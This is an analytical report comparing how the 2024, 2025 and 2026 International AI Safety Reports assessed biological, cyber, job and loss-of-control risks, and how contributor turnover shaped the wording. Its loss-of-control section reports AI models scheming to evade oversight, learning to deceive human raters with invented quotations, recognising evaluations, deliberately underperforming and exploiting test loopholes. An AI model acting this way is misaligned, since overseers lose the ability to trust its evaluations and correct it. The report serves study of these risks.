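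The forecasts are easier to check. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts gave AI models a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians, and a 50% chance of reaching 75% by 2030. Their median estimate was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

A pilot study cited in the same section comes closest to quantifying a disagreement between two groups. Researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median answer of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. When told to assume that AI systems would outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%. Much of the gap may therefore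 have come from doubt that AI would become that capable, rather than from disagreement about what would happen if it did.

Some of the numbers are less firm than they look. According to the section's summary, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the body gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold if the present trend continues. Both are consistent with fivefold growth a year, but the first assumes three years of it and the second five.

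Evidence against the lower end of the range has also accumulated quickly. The 2026 report projected from existing trends that AI agents would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate. By December 2026, leading agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Any contributor who expected progress to stall in 2025 now has good reason to revise that view, but the published scenarios don't show whether anyone held it.

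## How did the assessment of each risk move from 2024 to 2026?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the contributors' account of biological weapons and cyberattacks became clearly more worrying. Their account of jobs became less reassuring, although they found little new evidence of harm. They described the pace of AI progress in much the same terms throughout. They said in every edition that existing systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control, but the rest of their discussion of that risk became less reassuring.

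| Question | Interim Report (May 2024) | 2025 Report (January 2025) | 2026 Report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | One company raised its rating of its best model from "low" to "medium" | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI finds and exploits some security flaws unaided | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI, which found 77% of the flaws in a competition |
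| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities | The same, with modest advances in relevant abilities | The same, but models more often recognise tests |
| Jobs | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses | The same | Economists disagree, and there are signs of weaker demand for early-career workers |
| Pace of progress | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | The same | A slowdown or plateau, the current rate, or dramatic acceleration |

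Work on the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024, and the 2026 Report draws on evidence published before December 2025. The first Key Update, from October 2025, contains much of the evidence that the 2026 summary condenses. The second covers safeguards and is less relevant here.

Some changes between editions add new test results or statistics, which a reader can trace to a study. Others describe expert opinion differently, for example by replacing "many economists" with "some", and are harder to check.

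### Biological weapons

In May 2024, Bengio and the other contributors found no strong evidence that existing AI systems could provide "uplift" in developing biological weapons, meaning help beyond what a person could get from the internet. The few available studies had mixed results. They had tested whether chatbots made dangerous information easier to find, but none had tested whether chatbots helped with practical laboratory work, which has historically required specialised training. In a footnote, the contributors questioned whether statistical significance was a good measure of risk and noted how hard it was to say how much extra information would be dangerous.

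The evidence changed with o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. The 2025 Report described OpenAI's tests of it. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above those of people with a relevant PhD 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to those of PhD holders 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. o1 also correctly answered 80% of questions about the release of a biological weapon, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

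OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium". The contributors listed this decision among their key findings, but the evidence behind it was limited. The figures came from OpenAI itself, which hadn't tested whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices carry out laboratory work with a chatbot's guidance. The model's laboratory instructions also left out important safety details, such as a warning that an experiment would produce an explosive substance.

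During 2025, attention moved from experts to novices. In the first Key Update, Bengio and the writers described how three companies had released their newest models with extra protection:

- OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons, though it had no definitive evidence that they would.
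- Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger security against theft of the model and tighter restrictions on misuse. It had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but it could not rule that out.
- Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it considered the model's technical knowledge an early warning sign.

A company can take a precaution without having found that its product is dangerous, so these decisions are weaker evidence than they may seem. The Key Update also included a study in which language models troubleshot virology laboratory protocols better than 94% of the experts tested. The study lacks the asterisk that the Report uses to mark work by AI companies, so it is a useful check on the companies' own results. However, it measured advice, and a novice with excellent advice may still fail in the laboratory.

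In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers "could not exclude the possibility" that their new models would assist novices. They added that it was still hard to assess how much material barriers hold back people who want such weapons.

Part of this movement is a change in the burden of proof. Both "no strong evidence" of a risk and "could not exclude the possibility" can mean that nobody knows, though the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming. In 2024 the contributors had already called large-scale threats from future systems hard to rule out. By 2026 they were making a similar point about products already on the market, and it now also concerned novices, a much larger group than people with a relevant PhD.

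The rest of the change reflects real gains by the models on relevant tests. The contributors described a smaller change in expert opinion. In 2024 "some experts" were concerned, and in October 2025 there was still "significant debate" about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones on which the 2026 report based its wording. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second overall (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*).

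### Cyberattacks

At the time of the Interim Report, AI could carry out simple cyberattacks but not difficult ones. Researchers had shown that a model could hack a highly insecure website by trial and error after a novice gave it security textbooks and directed it to the site. But models failed at multi-step tasks that needed longer planning. The Interim Report therefore found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks and so tip the balance towards attackers.

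By the end of 2024 there was more evidence, much of it from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in which AI systems find and fix security flaws in software. The 2025 Report stated that o1 had detected 79% of the flaws in a test from the Challenge, against 21% for GPT-4o. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

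Results on hacking exercises were weaker. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges in which the attacker tries to break into a protected system, the best score rose only from 10% to 17.5% between March and June 2024. Without guidance, models could not solve any challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. OpenAI kept o1's cyber risk rating at "low" even as it raised its biological risk rating.

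The 2026 summary reports another result from the DARPA competition, in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The first Key Update adds that AI repaired 61% of them, across 54 million lines of code. The 79% in the previous full edition comes from a different test, so the two figures can't be used to measure a trend.

The description of the flaws also changed. The Key Update called them "synthetic", meaning that people had created them for the test. Both descriptions could be accurate if the organisers had planted flaws in real programs. But readers of the 2026 summary will probably assume that AI found 77% of the mistakes that programmers had made by accident. Nobody could calculate that percentage, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws real software contains.

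Evidence about actual attackers matters more than either score. The 2025 Report said that state-sponsored groups had used AI to translate technical papers, study publicly disclosed flaws and get help with scripts. By October 2025, companies were also reporting that criminal groups used AI, and that some attackers used it to generate code for hacking tools. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported malicious language models for sale or use on the open and dark web. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that state-sponsored and criminal groups were "actively using" AI in their operations. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' reports on misuse of their own products, so it probably misses attackers who use other models or avoid detection.

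The Key Update noted significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to complete a full cyberattack without guidance, and described people working with AI as the main near-term threat. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was nonetheless almost certain (95–100%) that AI would make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027.

In both 2025 and 2026, the contributors left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender repair it. They said attackers would gain if AI automated an attack task but not the matching defence, or if hospitals and small firms could not afford the defensive tools. New evidence about what AI can do has not resolved the question, since the answer also depends on how quickly organisations install repairs.

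Events in late 2026 showed that AI can help find critical flaws in important real software. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) that researchers had found two such flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, through audits using OpenAI and Google models.

### Loss of control

In the first two editions, the contributors reported a "broad consensus" that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues stated this as fact, without mentioning a consensus.

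The Interim Report of 2024 and the 2025 Report describe the same three camps on future systems. The main difference is in the middle camp, which takes loss of control seriously because it would be so severe. The Interim Report describes this camp as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, while the 2025 Report uses "modest-likelihood". Neither edition cites a survey beside the sentence, so the change might reflect a shift in expert opinion or a writer's preference for a different word.

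The 2026 executive summary leaves out the camps and has no estimate of how likely experts think loss of control is. It describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, but no longer calls them "hypothetical future scenarios", as in 2025.

The 2025 chapter is the most useful for understanding what the camps disagree about. Bengio and the other contributors distinguished "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They treated the likelihood of active loss of control as depending on whether future systems will be able to undermine control and whether they would use that ability.

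The International AI Safety Report listed ten abilities that researchers had proposed as relevant to loss of control, including deception, hacking, AI development and awareness of one's own situation. According to the report, AI might develop enough of these abilities within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but was otherwise unlikely to. An expert's view on loss of control therefore depends partly on how fast they expect AI to progress.

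The new evidence on capability came mostly from tests of o1. An outside research organisation commissioned by OpenAI reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means achieving goals by evading human oversight. The contributors called the overall advance modest.

On whether systems would use such capabilities, the 2025 chapter cites an experiment on a common training method, in which a system learns to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers gave the raters too little time to check summaries of texts carefully. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, often with invented quotations. The experiment shows how training can reward deception without anyone intending it, but not that a system would resist being switched off.

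The theoretical argument for that is older and hardly changed between the editions. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid interference, because it can't achieve that goal if someone switches it off. Mathematical models support this reasoning for idealised agents. In 2024, Bengio and the other contributors objected that most of these models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers influence which goals a system acquires. In 2025, they similarly objected that some important models treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely.

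The evidence that appeared in 2025 was about testing. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues described a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and produced misleading outputs, for example by underperforming. Nearly all of this evidence came from laboratory settings, and other research found that these abilities were not yet good enough to cause harm in real use. Bengio and colleagues saw some hope in reading the models' written reasoning, but noted that it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

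In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This weakens their statement that current systems lack the capabilities to escape control, since confidence in it depends partly on the same kind of testing. The contributors made both points in the same paragraph but did not say how much the problems with testing should reduce confidence in that statement.

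The reassurance has held up reasonably well since then, but the problem with testing has grown. The evaluation group METR wrote in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

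### Jobs

In 2024, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that many economists expected new jobs, and more demand in sectors that AI had not automated, to offset job losses from automation, possibly completely. There was historical support for this view, since more than 60% of people employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Other economists thought AI might destroy jobs faster than the economy created them, especially if companies designed it to replace workers rather than assist them. A few studies considered AI that could do virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people, and found that wages could collapse. The contributors described such extreme scenarios as "relatively fringe" among economists.

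The 2025 summary has almost the same sentence about many economists. The description of the pessimists changed more. In the chapter on jobs, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that some researchers expected AI to reduce average wages or employment once it passed a certain level of capability. They called these claims "controversial", which suggests an active dispute rather than the small minority implied by "relatively fringe".

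The statistics hadn't become much more alarming in the meantime. The contributors cited a 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues, which found that more than 24% of US workers used generative AI at least once a week. Among firms that used AI, 27% reported that it had replaced some workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. The contributors also repeated the Interim Report's estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones.

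The clearest evidence of harm came from freelance writers. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs posted on one online platform by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. Freelance platforms tend to show effects early because clients can stop hiring at once, which also makes these platforms a poor guide to how quickly ordinary employers will cut staff.

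In October 2025, the first Key Update reported that employment of young workers might be declining in occupations with high AI use. Other studies found falling employment in occupations where AI could automate novice tasks or replace skills such as translation. Several studies found no effect on total employment or wages.

The finding about young workers seems to conflict with the 2025 Report, in which the contributors noted that less experienced workers often gained the most from AI and that customer service agents became 14% more productive on average. Such gains could help beginners, but an employer may hire fewer of them if AI lets one beginner do the work of several or lets an experienced employee do a beginner's tasks. The evidence so far can't show which effect will be larger across the economy.

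In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some economists expected job losses to be offset, where earlier they had written that many did. Other economists, they wrote, argued that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. They reported no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They also became more confident that AI would automate tasks. In 2025 they wrote that AI had "the potential to automate" a very wide range of tasks, and in 2026 that it "will likely automate" a wide range of cognitive tasks.

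On jobs, the reported spread of opinion changed more than the evidence did. The summaries cite no poll that would justify changing "many" to "some", and the finding of no overall effect is what the optimists of 2024 would have predicted, at least in the short term. Rapid progress in AI may explain the change. In 2025 the contributors had written that the effect on jobs would depend largely on how quickly capabilities improved, so an economist who agreed and then saw AI improve quickly could reasonably have become more worried before anyone lost a job.

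The 2026 wording still fits the US data fairly well. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) that unemployment was 4.0%. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, a small number for such a large economy.

### Pace of progress

The range of expected speeds for AI progress hardly changed in two years. In the first two editions it ran from slow to extremely rapid. Bengio and the other contributors added in 2025 that the available evidence supported each possibility. In 2026, they considered it plausible that progress would slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

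In the Interim Report, the main disagreement was over whether developers could make much more progress by "scaling", or training models with more computing power and data. Optimists thought past gains already showed real improvements in reasoning, and that more computing power and moderate new ideas could produce AI at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Sceptics thought current systems lacked causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible understanding of the world, and that only rare conceptual breakthroughs could supply these.

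Some of the evidence in the 2025 Report weakened the sceptics' case. In 2021, models scored about 5% on MATH, a set of problems ranging from primary school to competition level, and in 2024 o1 scored 94.8%. Developers had also found that they could improve results by giving a finished model more computing power to work on each problem. Bengio and the other contributors wrote that this might overcome earlier limitations or make up for weaker returns from larger training runs. Bengio's note on o3, added just before publication, gave further evidence against the sceptics.

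The contributors also had better evidence on whether scaling could continue. They cited an analysis of four possible constraints: electricity, chips, data, and the time needed to move information between chips. The analysis found that a training run with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 appeared technically feasible by 2030. It was less clear whether such a run would be worth the money or lead to comparable gains in usefulness.

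A 2024 experiment by Wijk and colleagues provided evidence on whether AI could speed up its own development. AI agents and human experts worked on the same open-ended AI research engineering tasks. The agents did better with time limits of two hours or less, and the humans did better with eight hours or more. An optimist could point out that agents had already beaten experts at short tasks, and a sceptic that research projects usually last much longer than eight hours.

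In October 2025, Bengio and the writers of the first Key Update had evidence for both sides:

| Evidence of rapid progress | Evidence of continuing limits |
|---|---|
| Several models solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reasoning models' scores fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions |
| The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025 | The best agents completed 30% of 175 workplace tasks in a simulated software firm |
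| The best score on a set of real software problems rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60% | Sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when using AI |

Much of the disagreement had therefore moved from whether AI would improve on tests to whether the gains would carry over to ordinary work. A model that solves Olympiad problems may still fail at everyday tasks. In one evaluation of open-ended web tasks, such as planning trips and making purchases, the best model succeeded only 12% of the time.

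The Key Update of October 2025 put the length of task that AI agents can complete at over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The 2026 Report, published in February, put it at only about half an hour because it counted tasks that agents complete reliably, while the Key Update counted tasks that they complete half the time. Both measures rose quickly.

The 2026 summary gives fewer reasons to expect a slowdown than the 2024 one. In 2024 the contributors asked whether AI needed new research breakthroughs and listed possible shortages of data, chips, capital and energy. The only examples in the 2026 summary are bottlenecks in data and energy. A shortage of electricity is easier to test for than a lack of "true" understanding, because electricity supply can be measured. The 2026 summary's example of what could speed up progress is AI systems accelerating AI research.

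The wide range was defensible because the new evidence was mostly about the past. Rapid gains between 2024 and 2025 made an immediate halt less likely, but contributors could not infer from them when electricity or data would run short. The contributors did narrow one expectation. In the 2026 introduction, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts expect AI to continue to improve, though this excludes few outcomes because improvement could still slow.

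Results from late 2026 have made the mathematical examples in the 2026 Report out of date. In December, Anthropic published a proof by one of its internal models that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

The evidence on AI speeding up AI research is more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

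## Do the changes in the text show that contributors changed their minds?

The changes in the text show only to a limited extent that contributors changed their minds. The 2025 Report is fairly good evidence that contributors learned more about what AI models could do, because almost the same people had produced the Interim Report eight months earlier. The 2026 Report is much weaker evidence, because more than half of the 2025 writers had left by then and the scope was narrower. A changed sentence could also reflect a compromise over wording or a decision by Bengio.

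### Who stayed and who left

Each edition opens with a list of its contributors, so readers can count the turnover between editions. The writer counts below include lead writers and chapter leads.

| Group | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | Served on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 16 | 29, including all 16 from the Interim Report | 33, including 13 from the 2025 Report | 4 |
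| Senior advisers | 26 | 32, including 25 from the Interim Report | 24, including 23 from the 2025 Report | 16 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33, including 30 from the Interim Report | 32, including 25 from the 2025 Report | 24 |

Of the 74 people in these groups in the first edition, Bengio's Interim Report, 71 returned for the second, the 2025 Report. One of the three who did not return was Paul Christiano, who took a job at the US AI Safety Institute.

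The turnover came after January 2025 and was heaviest among the writers. Only four people drafted all three editions: Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Stephen Casper of MIT, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The 2026 Report had nine lead writers, chapter leads and core writers in total. None of the four was among them, and only one of the nine, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, had written for an earlier full edition.

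The continuity is slightly greater than these figures show. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead of the first two editions, advised Bengio while he planned the 2026 Report and then became consultants to the team. Three former writers, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, commented on drafts as informal reviewers.

The new team was at work well before February 2026. Eighteen people wrote Bengio's first Key Update, published in October 2025, and 11 of them, including both lead writers, had not written for either earlier edition. That update shifted the focus of the biological weapons discussion from experts to novices, so the most alarming change in the text came from a mostly new group of writers.

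There was less turnover among the advisers and the panel. Of the 92 people listed as authors in the 2026 Report, 47 had some role in every edition. Most of the 47 reviewed drafts but did not write them.

### Which specialisms left and which arrived

Some writers left when their sections were dropped. Tobin South led the 2025 sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre led the section on copyright, according to the MIT Media Lab, where both did research. The 2026 Report has no section on privacy or copyright, and neither man is among its writers.

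The contributor lists don't show who wrote each section, so other cases are less certain. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon is known for measuring the energy used to train language models. Deborah Raji has audited commercial facial recognition for bias, and Chinasa Okolo studies AI in developing countries. All three wrote for the 2025 Report but not for the 2026 Report, which has no sections on the environment, bias or the global divide in AI research.

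Many of the 20 newcomers study the most advanced AI systems. Charlotte Stix works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar work at Forethought, which studies how society might handle a rapid transition to very powerful AI. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud had co-authored a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that people could gradually lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Carina Prunkl, a philosopher and one of the two lead writers, had published on AI and human autonomy before the 2026 Report gained a section on that subject.

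The turnover among contributors was mixed. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), left, as did Julian Michael, who works on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Usman Gohar, who has published on fairness in machine learning, joined. The senior advisers who left after 2025 included David Dalrymple, who runs a British research programme on guaranteed-safe AI, and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist.

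Still, people tend to study the risks they take seriously. If Bengio recruited specialists in frontier risks for a report on those risks, the writing group probably became more worried on average, even if no one changed their mind.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10 of the 29 writers in 2025 were seriously concerned about loss of control. The figure of 10 is invented, but 13 of the 29 writers did stay and 20 new ones joined.

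| | 2025 group | Those who stayed | Newcomers | 2026 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | 10 of 29 concerned (34%) | 5 of 13 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| Four of those who stayed become concerned | 10 of 29 concerned (34%) | 9 of 13 | 3 of 20 | 12 of 33 (36%) |

In the first case, the concerned share rises from a third to a majority. An accurate description of the group would have to change from "some" to "most", although no one has changed their mind. In the second, nearly a third of the continuing writers change their minds, but so few newcomers are concerned that the share rises by only two percentage points. An edition could therefore use the same phrase as the previous one even though many continuing contributors had changed their minds.

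The first case holds only if newcomers were almost twice as likely to be concerned as the old group. That is plausible if the organisers chose them for their knowledge of extreme risks, but nobody has published the newcomers' views.

The real link between writers' opinions and the text is looser than in this example, because the writers are supposed to describe the literature and the views of the wider field. But they choose which works to cite and whether to mention minority views, so who is in the group can still influence the wording.

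### Scope, the Chair and negotiated wording

The narrower scope alone explains some apparent changes of view. Loss of control takes up a larger share of the risks discussed in the 2026 edition than in the previous full edition. That share would have grown even if no contributor had raised their estimate of the risk, because the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and four other subjects.

Changes in the Report's scope are also hard to separate from changes in its contributors. Under the UK government's 2024 procedures, Bengio decided both what the Report covered and who wrote it. A copyright specialist whose section is cut has no obvious reason to stay, so their departure is not evidence of what they think about AI risk.

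Because Bengio had authority over the wording, changes in the text might reflect only his beliefs. But he was publicly concerned about extinction before the project began, and he had the same authority over every edition, so a later change of mind can't explain why the text became more worrying from one edition to the next. He might have become more willing to print what he already thought, but there is no evidence of this either way.

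Negotiation could explain changes in phrases such as "many economists" and "some economists", for which the contributors cited no poll. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from the British think tank Chatham House, described the Interim Report as "apparently developed by consensus". Bengio can overrule the panel, but he has to seek consensus first. The wording therefore depends heavily on the most reluctant members, and replacing one of them can change a sentence that the other 31 already accepted.

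Ciarán Seoighe, the only panel member to publish an objection, is not named as an author of the 2026 Report, and its milder description of internal disagreement does not show whether he would have objected again. He told Silicon Republic that much of the disagreement was about the extent and speed of the risks, and the published wording on those points is loose enough for both sides to accept.

Stephen Casper and Stephen Clare offered a rough measure of this looseness on The AI Policy Podcast. They searched the 2026 Report for words such as "uncertain", "unclear", "debate" and "lacking", and found 283 instances in about 150 pages of content, nearly two a page. Such words can come from negotiators who can't agree or from careful scientists with thin evidence. Outsiders would need the drafts, which are confidential, to tell which.

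### New evidence that everyone saw

New evidence best explains the changes to the passages on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The timing supports this, since OpenAI raised its biological risk rating before the contributors finished the 2025 Report, and three companies added safeguards to new models before the first Key Update described those safeguards. Clare said on the podcast that the writers had far more empirical evidence than in 2023, including more evaluations and concrete cases of AI's effects.

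Even if this evidence changed contributors' minds, their work on the Report may have had nothing to do with it. An expert who had never worked on the Report could have read the same company documents and drawn the same conclusion. Finding out whether participation made a difference would require comparing contributors with similar experts outside the project.

Clare described writing the Report as a chance to step back from the daily news and form a more coherent view of the past year. This is a plausible way to learn, since people who follow a field closely can miss slow trends, and a writer has to reconcile studies that a casual reader might pick from. However, he did not name any belief that he revised as a result.

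An unchanged passage doesn't prove that beliefs stayed the same either. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the Interim Report relied only on published sources and could not use classified or proprietary data. Several panel members work for governments, and one of them could have seen secret evidence and become much more worried without the text changing.

### Does a name on the Report mean agreement?

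The case for treating the text as evidence of learning depends on which contributors stayed. Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan disagreed in public about extinction risk in 2023, and both have advised on every edition since. They kept their names on the Report as its text on biological and cyber risks became more serious. Narayanan is willing to object publicly, as he did to the extinction statement. It's reasonable to infer that neither man thought the Report badly misdescribed the evidence.

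The 16 writers who found no strong evidence of biological risk in May 2024 all helped to write the 2025 Report, where OpenAI's raised rating was a key finding. Turnover can't explain that change, although one of the 13 new writers could have written the passage. The original 16 must at least have learned that o1 outperformed its predecessors on the tests described.

Contributors don't have to endorse the text to receive credit. The 2024 procedures give writers and senior advisers shared credit but don't ask anyone to approve the final version. An adviser who disliked a passage might stay to improve the next edition, or because the role brings prestige. The reasons for leaving are just as unclear. Nine of the 32 senior advisers of 2025 were gone a year later, and the lists explain only two of these departures. Pascale Fung had taken a job at Meta, and Olubayo Adekanmbi had taken one at EqualyzAI.

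The disclaimers support this reply. Up to and including the first Key Update, each stated that the text "does not represent" the views of Bengio, any single writer or adviser, or the supporting governments. This can't be literally true, because Bengio had the final say on every sentence and presumably believed a fair number of them. The sensible reading is that the text was not a statement on behalf of any one person.

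Bengio's second Key Update of November 2025 changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent", and Bengio and colleagues kept it in the 2026 Report. The new version is more accurate, because it allows a contributor to agree with all of the text, most of it or very little. The change was probably tidier drafting, not a sign that contributors had moved closer to the text, since it came within weeks of the first Key Update, under the same Chair and the same two lead writers.

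Pouget and colleagues write that their paper's authors need not agree with "every point", which suggests that they agreed with most. The Report's disclaimer is weaker evidence of agreement, because it doesn't commit any individual to any part of the text.

How much a signature reveals about a contributor's beliefs also depends on the sentence. Someone who thinks biological risk is exaggerated and someone who is very worried about it can both accept that OpenAI raised its rating, since that is a fact about a company. They would disagree about how likely an attack is, but on such questions the contributors usually wrote that "some experts" think one thing and others another, which both people can also accept.

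The continuing contributors therefore probably revised their beliefs about what models could do, at least between the first two editions. These are secondary beliefs in Sabatier's sense. The text gives hardly any evidence that the contributors changed their views on how dangerous AI is overall, or on how far to trust companies and governments to control it.

### Studies of the process

There appears to be no published survey of the contributors, no published set of interviews about whether their views changed, and no academic study of how the Report's writers reached their wording.

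Pouget and colleagues' 2024 paper comes closest, but it is about how to organise such assessments. It grew out of a workshop in July 2024, two months after the Interim Report, so it predates the heavy turnover and most of the changes in the text. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers could not have matched any change of mind a contributor described there to a name.

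Two of Kwan Yee Ng's coauthors on the paper were also close to the project. Claire Dennis worked in the secretariat for the 2025 Report, and Scott Singer joined the writing group for the 2026 Report. Their involvement gave them useful knowledge of the process, but it makes the paper less independent than an outside study.

*Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, examines how scientists reached their judgements in environmental assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet, partly through interviews with the people involved. The ice sheet case shows why the published text alone is not enough to establish what scientists believed. In its 2007 report, the IPCC gave a range for future sea level rise that excluded rapid changes in ice flow, because the scientists who wrote it did not think the science allowed an estimate.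 A reader who took that range as a record of what they feared would have underestimated their concern.

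## Which contributors have said that they changed their minds?

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both said that they changed their minds about AI risk in the first half of 2023, before the Report existed. Bengio has described two smaller changes since becoming Chair. OpenAI's o3 model did better on one test than he had thought possible, and his own research made him more hopeful that AI's dangers have a technical solution. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have not announced a change of mind. Most of their published position has stayed the same since April 2025, but they now give far more weight to the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

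None of the four gives work on the Report as a reason in the statements that record these changes. They are a poor sample of about a hundred contributors because they publish their opinions far more often than most. An expert who rarely writes for the public could have completely changed their mind without any public record of it.

### Bengio before the Report

In August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit, Bengio explained his change of mind in a blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that he had worked on AI since 1986 and for most of that time gave no thought to harmful uses, because the systems in his laboratory were so far from human ability. He had believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

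Bengio had already read the main argument for worrying before 2019, in a draft of *Human Compatible*. In that book Stuart Russell, later a senior adviser to the Report, warned that people might lose control of AI more capable than themselves. Bengio wrote that he understood the argument intellectually, but he still believed AI research was on a good path and thought the danger would matter only in a distant future.

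ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's mind. He first looked for its failures, and found enough incoherent answers to conclude that it was still far from "system 2" ability, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed, because the model had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually at least appear to reason.

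GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned visibly better. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed little in the design beyond using more computing power, more training and better data. But he had argued in his own papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients these models lacked, and he had spent over two years on a training method that might supply them. Since models were already improving without those ingredients, and someone might soon add them, he concluded that human-level AI was much closer than he had thought. He now estimated that it was 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

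Two more steps took Bengio from expecting an earlier date to serious alarm. One was an argument from Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because computers can copy what they have learned to one another extremely quickly, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits per second. The other was reading about AI safety, which convinced him that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

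Statements from the time support his account. *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, a page of Matuschak's personal notes, quotes Bengio as saying on 5 April 2023 that "my opinion on these topics has changed". Bengio added that a year earlier he probably would not have signed the open letter on pausing AI development. According to *Yoshua Bengio*, a TIME profile from the same year, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In June, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

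In the August post, Bengio also wrote that the change was hard because accepting the risks meant questioning the value of his own career. He thought that people tend to brush such thoughts aside to protect their self-image, and he gave his 20-month-old grandchild as a reason he could not. He said this bias could affect him as well as colleagues who disagreed with him, and he asked both sides to avoid overconfidence.

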